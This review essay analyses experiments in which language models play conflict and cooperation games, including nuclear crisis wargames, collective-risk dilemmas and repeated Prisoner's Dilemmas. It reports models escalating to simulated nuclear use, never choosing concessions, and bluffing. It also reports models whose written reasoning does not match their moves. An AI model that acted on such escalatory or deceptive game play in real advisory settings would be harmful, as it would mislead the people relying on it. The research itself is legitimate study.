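Chupilkin concludes that messages helped the agents build trust and a shared cooperative script. But the agents sent their messages together with their moves and could read each other's messages only from the next round on. The drop from 51 first-round wars to 33 therefore can't be due to anything they told each other.

Knowing that a channel existed may have been enough. An agent that expects to be able to talk has reason to think peace will last, and the mention of a public log may also have made the situation look more cooperative. The messages themselves could add little, because nearly all the games that got past the first round stayed peaceful with or without them (46 of 47 with messages, 28 of 29 without).

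The models nevertheless used the channel differently. One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side had to fear a surprise, though nothing could enforce this rule. GPT-5 also argued openly for attack more often than the other models did, in almost half of its messages. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, and Gemini about shared long-term gains.

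When agents could exchange messages, 79 percent of the wars had a single attacker, which Chupilkin takes as a sign that communication mainly prevents mutual first strikes. Much of that share follows from each agent attacking less often, which makes simultaneous attacks rarer still. If the agents had chosen their moves independently, about two thirds of the wars would already have been one-sided.

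### Two readings of the same prompt

In the basic game, the agents' written reasoning gave two opposing arguments. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet held back "to signal cooperation and test if we can establish a mutually beneficial pattern", and in later rounds argued that attacking would give up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single gain.

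Chupilkin sorted the entries by recurring phrases. Cooperation under an unknown horizon appeared in 50.8 percent of them and precaution or preemption in 27.9 percent, even though most games ended in war. This is because a peaceful game produces 20 entries, while a game that ends in war in round one produces only two. The 28 peaceful games therefore produced about 84 percent of all entries, and Sonnet alone produced about 60 percent.

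It's also unclear how well the entries explain the moves. The prompt lists the action first, then the message and then the reasoning, so a model that fills in the fields in order writes its justification after its choice. Chupilkin warns against treating the logs as a direct view of what the model was thinking.

Part of the difference between GPT-5 and Sonnet may come from how they interpreted the rules, rather than from how far they trusted the other side. The prompt omits δ, the size of the payoffs, and whether payoffs add up from round to round. Sonnet's argument about a "stream" assumes that they do. An agent could instead read the ranking as a list of ways the whole game can end. Attacking a peaceful opponent would then be the best possible result in any round, and lasting peace could not be an equilibrium. One GPT-5 agent wrote that attack "strictly dominates" doing nothing, which is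 true of a single round but not necessarily of a game in which payoffs from peaceful rounds add up.

The payoffs also give an agent two possible reasons to attack, fear and opportunism. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, removed the opportunism in a game with human players. A player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far and most future ones and could not strike back, but the attacker gained nothing. They found no pure malice but a strong fear of it. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that fear led up to 80 percent of the participants in that game to strike, although trust could also build peaceful relations. Prompting GPT-5 with the same payoffs would help show whether it attacks to protect itself from the other agent or to win the prize.

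### Copies of one model, and one wording

Every game paired copies of the same model, so Sonnet's perfect record in the basic game was only against itself. Because the prompt doesn't identify the other agent, we can estimate how a game between Sonnet and GPT-5 would begin. GPT-5 would still attack in the first round about 78 percent of the time and Sonnet would still hold back, so about 78 percent of the games would end immediately, with Sonnet as the victim. Averaging the two models' self-play war rates would give 47.5 percent and wouldn't show that Sonnet suffers all the losses.

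When agents can see and respond to each other's moves, self-play is an even worse guide to how they will behave with other models. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models that always cooperated with copies of themselves ended up in mutual defection when they played with a smaller model that defected.

Chupilkin checked the results in three ways. The treatment effects point in the same direction within each model, except for Sonnet with messages, where there were no wars left to prevent. The effects also keep the same order when any one model is left out. In a regression that allows for differences between models, a third agent raises the risk of war by 16.3 percentage points, a known end raises it by 35, and messages lower it by 22.5, with standard errors between 4.5 and 5.8 points.

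These checks show that the pattern doesn't come from one unusual model, but they all use the same wording. Chupilkin replies that there is no defined set of all possible prompts to sample from, and that even a trivial change may turn the experiment into a different game. That is a good reason not to expect identical percentages from another prompt, but it leaves open whether the order of the four versions would stay the same if, for example, the actions had neutral labels instead of ATTACK and DO_NOTHING. Chupilkin also cautions that the results are not evidence of how states would behave, and that the game leaves out private information, shifts in power, alliances and domestic politics.

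### Does cooperation respond to the stakes?

Chupilkin varied the number of players and what they knew, but not how much they stood to lose. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varies the potential loss in a collective-risk dilemma, where players cooperate by paying into a common fund rather than by showing restraint. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into the fund and then sees what the others paid. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability r.

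An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units, or 2 per round, and leaves 20 for certain. If the others pay exactly their shares, a player who pays nothing makes the group miss the target and keeps 40 with probability 1−r. Paying the fair share is therefore at least as good when 20 ≥ 40(1−r), or r ≥ 1/2. Below that level, the group does best if nobody pays. Nobody paying is an equilibrium at every risk level below certainty, because one player's 40 units can't reach the target alone. Above 1/2, there is also a cooperative equilibrium, even though everyone knows which round is the last. The disaster comes after that round, so a player who withholds a payment in it still risks losing their remaining units.

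Huynh and colleagues tested five models at 11 risk levels, from 0 to 100 percent, first with six copies of the same model in each group. They also ran a version with neutral wording, in which the prompt told each player that only its own final cash mattered. The table gives the average amount a player paid over the whole game.

| Model | Basic prompt, r=0 | r=0.1 | r=0.5 | r=0.9 | Goal stated, r=0 | r=0.1 | r=0.9 |
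|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

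With the basic prompt, four of the models paid about the same at every positive risk level. Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share. It paid more at 90 percent risk than at 10 percent, but most of that difference disappeared when Huynh and colleagues repeated the test. Human groups are more sensitive to the risk. In the original experiment, they reached the target in half of the games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each participant in that experiment received €40, and a successful group's contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

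A very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 percent chance of 40, so paying steadily at low risk is not necessarily a mistake. At zero risk, however, paying only makes the payer poorer and doesn't help anyone else, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Luna paid about as much as usual.

Stating the goal removed most of these pointless payments for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while neutral wording without a goal left most of them. But both models still paid the full share at a risk of only 10 percent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed a small amount at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Qwen3-235B paid somewhat more as the risk rose, but never enough for its group to reach the target.

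In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked one player in each group which earned more on average, paying 2 every round in a group that succeeds or paying nothing in a group that fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent. The players who gave these answers paid an average of 20.1 units at a risk of 10 percent and 20.3 at 90 percent. Qwen3-235B always answered that paying nothing was better, but kept paying. Correct reasoning in answer to a question is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act, which is another reason to be cautious about the arguments in Chupilkin's logs.

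### Scripted partners

Huynh and colleagues also tested whether each model adjusts to other policies, which groups of copies can't show. They placed the model with five scripted partners who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. They ran 1,000 games across five risk levels and found the best reply by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten payments.

An agent's best reply is to pay nothing if its partners always pay 0, because the group cannot reach the target, or if they always pay 4, because the group reaches it without the agent's help. If its partners always pay 2, the best reply is to pay nothing when the risk is below 1/2 and 20 units when it is above 1/2. The same is true with the copying partners, who also end up paying 2 every round.

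| Model | Total paid beside partners who pay 0 | Beside partners who pay 2 | Beside partners who pay 4 | Paid after the outcome was settled (partners pay 0 / pay 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 / 16.2 |

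The models contributed something in all 1,000 games. Their play was exactly optimal in 186 games, and in each of those they contributed 20 units, so they found the best reply only when it matched their usual contribution. Huynh and colleagues call this cooperation without adaptation, because the groups look cooperative but the amount they contribute hardly depends on whether cooperation is worthwhile.

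The title describes the models' response to risk better than their response to partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in payments when playing with the three fixed types of partner, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. Risk would have explained half of the variation in a perfect best responder's payments. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped paying once the outcome was settled. Their earlier payments may have been a reasonable way to find out what kind of partners they had, since nobody had told them that the others followed a script. That reason doesn't justify the payments that Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept making when paying could no longer change anything.

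The best-response test is also somewhat unfair to the models. It scores them on their own expected cash, but the scripted games used the basic prompt, which has no instruction to maximise it and states that the group "must" reach the target. Huynh and colleagues tested that instruction only in self-play and with one wording. Other prompt changes had large effects on particular models. One rewording that kept every rule lowered Grok 4.20's average payment from 35.1 to 20.6 units, while removing two hints about an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's from 18.4 to 34.7.

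### When a cooperative group misses by one payment

Qwen3-235B almost always paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Its groups reached the target in only two of 110 self-play games, although all 110 would have succeeded if each player had repeated its previous move in the last round. Suppose the fund stands at 108 before the last round, the risk is 90 percent and the other five players each pay 2. The sixth player has 22 units left. It can pay 2 and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and keep 2.2 on average. In mixed groups with exactly 108 in the fund, Qwen3-235B paid nothing 92 percent of the time.

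A single Qwen3-235B player was therefore enough to make most groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fail, because Gemini pays exactly its share and leaves no margin. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to pay slightly more than its share, and five copies of it with one Qwen3-235B player succeeded in all 30 games. The extra payments are wasteful by the best-response measure, but they protected the group against one player's shortfall.

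GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem when it played with copies of itself. When the fund stood at 108 before the last round, so that every payment of 2 was needed, its groups reached the target in 92 percent of 99 games. When they were ahead of schedule, with 110 to 118 in the fund, they reached it in only 27 percent of 26 games. Any one player could then hold back without harm if the other five paid, but too many held back.

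## Simulated nuclear crises and wargames

Chupilkin's agents could only attack or do nothing. Governments in a crisis have many steps in between, from recalling an ambassador to putting nuclear forces on alert, most of which they can reverse. Wargames give language models a similar range of moves, along with a story about what each side stands to lose. This gives players more ways to show restraint but makes it harder to work out what restraint is worth to them.

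In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They often entered arms races but rarely launched nuclear strikes. No model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4 and the other models in that study are now several generations old.

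### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but State Beta has the larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 rounds.

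In each round, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match. Both sides act at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the next round, so a signal can't serve as an offer for the current round.

The actions form a ladder of 30 steps, an idea that Payne takes from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models see only verbal descriptions, but the program gives each step a number:

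- Eight concessions run from complete surrender (−95) to a symbolic gesture (−5).
- "Return to Start Line" is 0.
- Protests, sanctions and conventional war run from 3 to 100.
- Nuclear signalling starts at 125, and the first nuclear strike on a military target is 450.
- A threat to destroy cities is 850, and all-out nuclear war is 1000.

Accidents can also make a player's action more escalatory than the one it chose. Whenever a player chooses an action at 125 or above, the program has a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher. Only the affected player is told of the accident. Even at the lowest rate, two sides that stay at the nuclear level for ten rounds have a 64 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have explained them in their public statements, but none did, and their opponents interpreted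 the accidents as deliberate escalation.

### Nuclear use and the unused concessions

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. Press accounts differ on whether the 95 percent refers to threats or to use, probably in part because the paper reports the same percentage for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. At least one side did so in every game.

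The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of the 14 times it played a side.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | All-out war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high, because they include every action at 450 or above, and the steps at 850 and 950 are threats rather than strikes. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figures for all-out war include both deliberate and accidental escalation. Gemini chose it deliberately in the fourth round of a scenario where each side believed the other was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing 725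 and 950.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions and after 27 percent of 285 explicit conditional threats. Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the remaining 73 percent of conditional threats include cases in which the opponent stayed at the same level. To tell whether threats made matters worse, we would also need to know how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

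### Could both sides gain from restraint?

The scoring is a simpler explanation for much of this. After each round, the side that acted at the higher level gains territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two levels, and the other side loses the same amount. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Otherwise, whoever is ahead at the end wins.

The balance therefore stays the same whether both sides return to the start line or both use tactical nuclear weapons. In the notation used earlier, T > R = P > S. Payne compares the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because the players move simultaneously, but a Prisoner's Dilemma requires R > P. In this game, the two sides do no better when both cooperate than when both defect.

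Repetition can't create cooperation if the players care only about winning, because the game is then zero-sum, and in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives each player its minimax payoff. The folk theorem supports cooperation only where both players can get more than that. Some of Payne's games also started with one side 0.3 points behind, so that side would have lost if both had held back until the end.

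The rules do include some shared losses. Fighting wears down both armies, and if both sides use tactical nuclear weapons, each loses about 23 percent of its conventional forces per round. But the size of the surviving forces doesn't decide who wins. If both sides choose all-out nuclear war in the same round, the game ends in mutual destruction. As in Chicken, they share an interest in avoiding that outcome, but a side that launches alone can win.

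Another rule rewards crossing the nuclear threshold with a tactical weapon, because doing so makes later strategic threats more valuable. Until someone has acted at 450 or above, a strategic threat of 850 or 950 earns only as much territory as an ordinary nuclear threat of 350.

The scenarios also discourage backing down. In the alliance scenario, doing so sets off "a cascade of defections", and in the first-strike scenario, "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". None of the seven describes a settlement that both sides would prefer to a fight. Under these rules, a concession widens the gap in the opponent's favour. It helps the player who makes it only if it persuades the opponent to de-escalate later and the player then takes advantage of that.

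Something like this happened in one game between Claude and Gemini. Claude opened the first-strike scenario by returning to the start line, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Both showed restraint for a while, but Claude gradually escalated further than Gemini and won by a knockout.

A cooperative equilibrium could still exist if the models cared about something the scoring left out. Payne notes that the code does not specify what a state should ultimately want. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its aim as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Two players who both valued avoiding nuclear war more than winning would have a reason to restrain each other, but that reason would come from the models' own preferences, which the tournament doesn't measure separately.

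### The three games between copies

Payne uses the self-play games to argue that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. The ratings in the table are those the models gave each other for doing what they said they would do.

| Players | Scenario | Mutual credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | Power transition | High | Round 4 | 7 rounds |
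| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | Alliance | High | Round 6 | 40 rounds |
| Two copies of Gemini | Resource race | Low | Round 1 | 9 rounds |

The Claude game moved very fast. In round five, when the rising power was 3.95 points behind, one copy ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, reasoning that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure worked. Two rounds later, the rising power threatened to destroy cities (850) while its opponent chose a lesser nuclear threat (350). That gap completed a swing of almost nine points and won the rising power the game.

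However, the two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and they never used a nuclear weapon. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level sooner than either of the other pairs. Credibility alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a pair escalates. Payne's narrower point, that it matters what each side is credibly committed to doing, fits all three games. But each pair played once, in a different scenario, so the scenarios could also explain the differences. Several pairs played the alliance scenario, which allows a somewhat better comparison. Claude against Gemini reached 850 and lasted 16 rounds, GPT-5.2 against Claude reached 575 and lasted 19, and GPT-5.2 against itself stayed at 125 or below for all 40 rounds.

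The GPT-5.2 game came closest in the tournament to lasting mutual restraint. It ended with one side 0.48 points behind, and Payne's rules counted that side as the loser. "Restraint" here mostly means stopping short of nuclear weapons. Across GPT-5.2's games without a deadline, its average action was 78, just below a full-scale conventional assault at 80, though some rounds may have been calmer.

The two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed peaceful, but that doesn't show whether they were in equilibrium. GPT-5.2's games against other models suggest how it would have responded if its partner had escalated. It lost all four of the games that had no deadline. In round 13 of the alliance scenario, Claude was using tactical nuclear weapons while GPT-5.2 stayed at nuclear signalling and promised "appropriate measures". Over the whole tournament, GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as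 Claude, and often failed to carry them out. A copy that wanted to win could therefore have beaten the other by escalating, so under the tournament's scoring the pair cooperated without being in a cooperative equilibrium.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 rounds. The table gives wins and losses, excluding self-play.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
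|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline, with the median of the highest level it reached in a game rising from 175 to 900. In the last round of the resource race, it was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points in round 11 of 12 and thought that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won by a knockout.

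Backward induction predicts fighting from the start, as in most of Chupilkin's games with a known end, but GPT-5.2 often waited. In the regime-survival scenario, it spent 18 rounds building a record of doing less than it threatened, then ordered nuclear strikes that an accident turned into all-out war. Its reasoning is more like that of a player with nothing left to lose than that of a player who has worked backwards from the end.

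Even in the games "without a deadline", the models knew that play would stop after 40 rounds. One game between Claude and GPT-5.2 reached round 40, in which Claude signalled nuclear posturing (175) but instead threatened to destroy cities (850), leaving GPT-5.2 no round in which to respond.

The samples are small, but the reversal is unlikely to be luck. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the deadline had made no difference, three wins and three losses would fall into exactly this pattern one time in 20. It's less certain that the deadline caused the reversal, because Payne's scenarios with deadlines also included threats of regime change and imminent nuclear attack. Half of the deadline games also ended in a knockout more than two rounds before time ran out.

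Payne hypothesizes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards preferred answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm prohibition. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. But anyone who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without a deadline would have predicted its games with a deadline badly.

### Does escalation come from the game or the model?

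If Payne's scoring encouraged escalation, changing the game should change the outcome. League and Dawson's simulated border crisis gives this idea some support. In the two peaceful versions, the players set their own agendas. They carried out nuclear demonstrations in the first but not in the second, even though one side, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons in the second. Only instructing Red to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use.

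That instruction can work by changing the payoffs. With T=3, R=2 and W=1, peace is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. If the instruction makes an unresolved dispute a near-failure for Red, and Red's R falls from 2 to 1.2, Red's threshold rises to 0.9. Blue may be as peaceful as before, but a cooperative equilibrium requires both sides to keep the peace. New weapons may not have this effect, because they can leave the value of peace unchanged.

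League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They qualify this claim because they had few runs and their setup differed from Payne's in two ways whose effects they couldn't separate. Their first two versions specified no goals, and their players wrote moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. A menu could matter because it shows players nuclear options every round. In Payne's ladder, 21 of the 30 steps are escalatory.

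However, letting players write their moves in free text can't be enough to keep the peace, since the players in the third version did so too. A menu of moves and a menacing scenario don't always lead to nuclear war either, as the game between the two copies of GPT-5.2 shows. The missing case is a game with a menu and no specified goal. League and Dawson propose to cover it with a few hundred runs of a single model version in a single scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves independently.

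Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, look for the cause in the models' training data. In their view, the published literature on nuclear strategy is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains much less on how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Since officials discuss their doubts in private, a model trained on public text would learn the threats without those doubts.

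Payne's transcripts fit this account. The models discussed escalation dominance and the line between conventional and nuclear war without detailed instructions to do so, and Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, much as Cold War strategists did. But Payne's prompts mentioned "escalation control" and gave the leaders Cold War biographies, which would steer any player who had read those strategists towards their ideas.

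In the study by Rivera and colleagues, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. GPT-4-Base should reflect its training text more directly than a finished chatbot does. It may also have behaved this way because it was worse at following instructions, as Rivera and colleagues expected it to be.

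Training data alone can't explain why the same model behaves so differently from one game to the next. GPT-5.2 behaved differently with and without a deadline, though its training data was the same, and the players in the border crisis found ways to de-escalate until Red received its objective. Training data also can't easily explain differences between models, since all the large developers presumably train on the classics of nuclear strategy. Panda and Reddie call their account plausible but do not test it.

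The two explanations are compatible. Training may determine which moves a model considers and how it judges them, while the objective determines when those moves seem worthwhile. League and Dawson's experiment would show how much each contributes. If the literature is the main cause, a model should escalate even without being given a goal or a menu of moves.

### Crises based on real disputes

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) examines the effect of framing on a much larger scale. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, with 30 decisions in each game. Prompts that presented American coercion as a real possibility made all eight models more escalatory and halved the probability of a peaceful equilibrium. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's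 right to self-determination brought escalation in the English-language games back near its baseline.

The dispute also creates a second cooperation problem, among the allies. Most members of an alliance may want to stop its strongest member from coercing a weaker one, but each would rather someone else confront it. Stopping the coercion therefore requires enough members to act together, which is harder to achieve than mutual restraint between two rivals.

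The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games, and only three of the eight models ever did so. The other 98 percent may also include peaceful games, in which Denmark kept Greenland and nobody used force. Denmark would probably prefer that result.

Adl and Williams also estimate how much weight each model gives to material gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping commitments, by finding the weights that best explain its moves. The weights differed systematically between Chinese and Western models. These weights help compare models within one game, but the strong effect of framing is a reason to doubt that they would be the same in another game.

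A reconstruction of the Cuban Missile Crisis produced the most peaceful results of all. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, ran it 60 times, and 56 of the resulting paths ended in de-escalation. Their procedure differs from Payne's in almost every respect:

1. The two sides take turns, and the model playing the active side proposes one to three possible actions. A path has at most four moves.
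2. Another model, acting as a neutral evaluator, gives both sides a payoff for each possible ending.
3. A program works backwards from these payoffs to find the subgame perfect equilibrium.

The players never had to trust each other under uncertainty, because the program compared the complete paths for them. The result shows that the models described a crisis in which de-escalation was the equilibrium, but not whether they would have found that equilibrium in simultaneous play.

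The models could also draw on knowledge of how the 1962 missile crisis ended. Such knowledge can affect play, as in League and Dawson's set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game world. But if the models had simply recited the missile crisis, they should have followed the historical sequence from the beginning. A language model sorted each move into one of four types, such as escalation or signalling, and Jansen and Pehlke compared these types with the historical ones.

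| Paths | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves (17 runs) | 53% | 29% | 65% | – |
| Four moves (43 runs) | 53% | 44% | 35% | 100% |

Random guessing among four types would match about 25 percent of the time. The models did better than that in the early moves but were still far from reproducing history. Among the longer paths, only the ending matched every time.

One would expect that pattern if the models had memorized the outcome better than the events that led to it. This knowledge would most likely enter through the evaluator. A model that associates withdrawal and mutual assurances with a famous success will tend to give them high payoffs, and backward induction will then select a path that leads to them. But an evaluator with no knowledge of 1962 might also score a settlement above nuclear war, so the peaceful endings don't prove that the models relied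 on memorized history.

A control would help decide between these explanations. Jansen and Pehlke could run the same procedure on a fictional crisis with the same structure, or on a disguised version of July 1914. If the fictional crisis also ended peacefully and the disguised one didn't always end in war, memory would be a less convincing explanation.

### What wargames between models can measure

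Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to run wargames with language models as the players, because a wargame puts people in a difficult situation to study their judgement, while a game between models provides data about models. They think language models are better used to write scenarios, assist human players and analyse the notes afterwards.

League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about how humans would fight, but they want to study the machines for their own sake. If human-AI teams make future decisions, the machine's advice will be part of those decisions, and a government would want to know what its rival's system is likely to recommend. They also warn that running the same model a thousand times precisely measures its behavior in that game but can't reveal a bias that affects every run. To detect such a bias, researchers need to compare the model with something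 outside it.

Language models' play can be compared with human play or with calculated equilibria, but the choice of game limits which comparison is available. League and Dawson's border crisis is an open-ended wargame, a type that *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses as an application for language models. Players can invent a way to de-escalate that no designer thought of, but without a fixed list of moves and payoffs, nobody can calculate whether taking it is an equilibrium. Payne's ladder has such a list, but to test for cooperation it would also need a payoff that both sides receive for staying off the upper steps.

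## Strategies that models choose and how they fare in populations

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rewards both sides for restraint, and it is simple enough for researchers to write down an agent's whole policy. But a game in which both sides cooperate doesn't show what that whole policy is. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models that a game would last at least ten rounds, then had them play ten rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. Every model cooperated in every round of all 15 games. When the researchers asked them separately what they would do after a betrayal, Llama 3.3 went back to cooperating about a quarter of the time, while the other four always defected, and GPT-4o would then have kept defecting permanently.

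A policy that depends only on the previous round consists of an opening move and a reply to each of that round's four possible outcomes. If all five choices are deterministic, there are 2⁵ = 32 such policies. A game in which both sides always cooperate reveals only the opening move and the reply to mutual cooperation, so eight of the 32 policies produce the same record. These eight include unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

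### Asking for every reply

Pal and colleagues filled in the five entries by questioning the models. In each prompt, they described the game using neutral letters for the two actions, reported one possible outcome of the previous round, and told the model to answer with a single letter and no explanation. The payoffs were T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings meant to keep its answers fairly constant. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers.

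| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being betrayed | After betraying | After both defected | Closest known policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

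Forgiver defects only when the other side has just betrayed it, and generous tit-for-tat sometimes overlooks a betrayal. Most of the models cooperated because the game was repeated. When the prompt described a single round with no further contact, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 answers, and Llama still cooperated every time.

Pal and colleagues could use a policy's five entries to calculate how it would do against opponents it had never met. A policy passes their Nash test if no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it does. They only had to check the 32 yes-or-no policies as opponents, because a known theorem guarantees that if any opponent can do better, one of those can. A "partner" is a policy that passes the test and also cooperates fully with its copy. A "rival" never earns less than its opponent, whichever policy it plays against.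 Constant defection passes the Nash test and is a rival, so passing the test does not show that a policy is cooperative.

In an endless game, all five models' policies were partners. When the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's policies were partners.

Constant defection can earn only slightly more than cooperation against Claude's policy, Forgiver. A constant defector wins the first round, meets one round of retaliation, and then faces a cooperating Forgiver again. It earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 per round, which is what two cooperators each get. Defection therefore gains nothing in an endless game, but if the game may stop, getting the 5 first is an advantage. Constant defection is worth (5+δ)/(1−δ²) and cooperation 3/(1−δ), so defection is worth more for every δ below 1. The difference is about 0.3 percent at δ=0.99 and 22 percent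 at δ=0.5.

### How the replies change with the game

Pal and colleagues then added the stopping probability, 1−δ, to the prompt and asked again. For each policy that failed the Nash test, they drew a million random opponents and counted how many earned more against it than it earned against itself.

| Model | Stops with 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 22% | 50% | 100% |
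| Gemini 2.5 Pro | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | partner | partner | partner | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 13% | 34% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | partner | partner | partner | partner |

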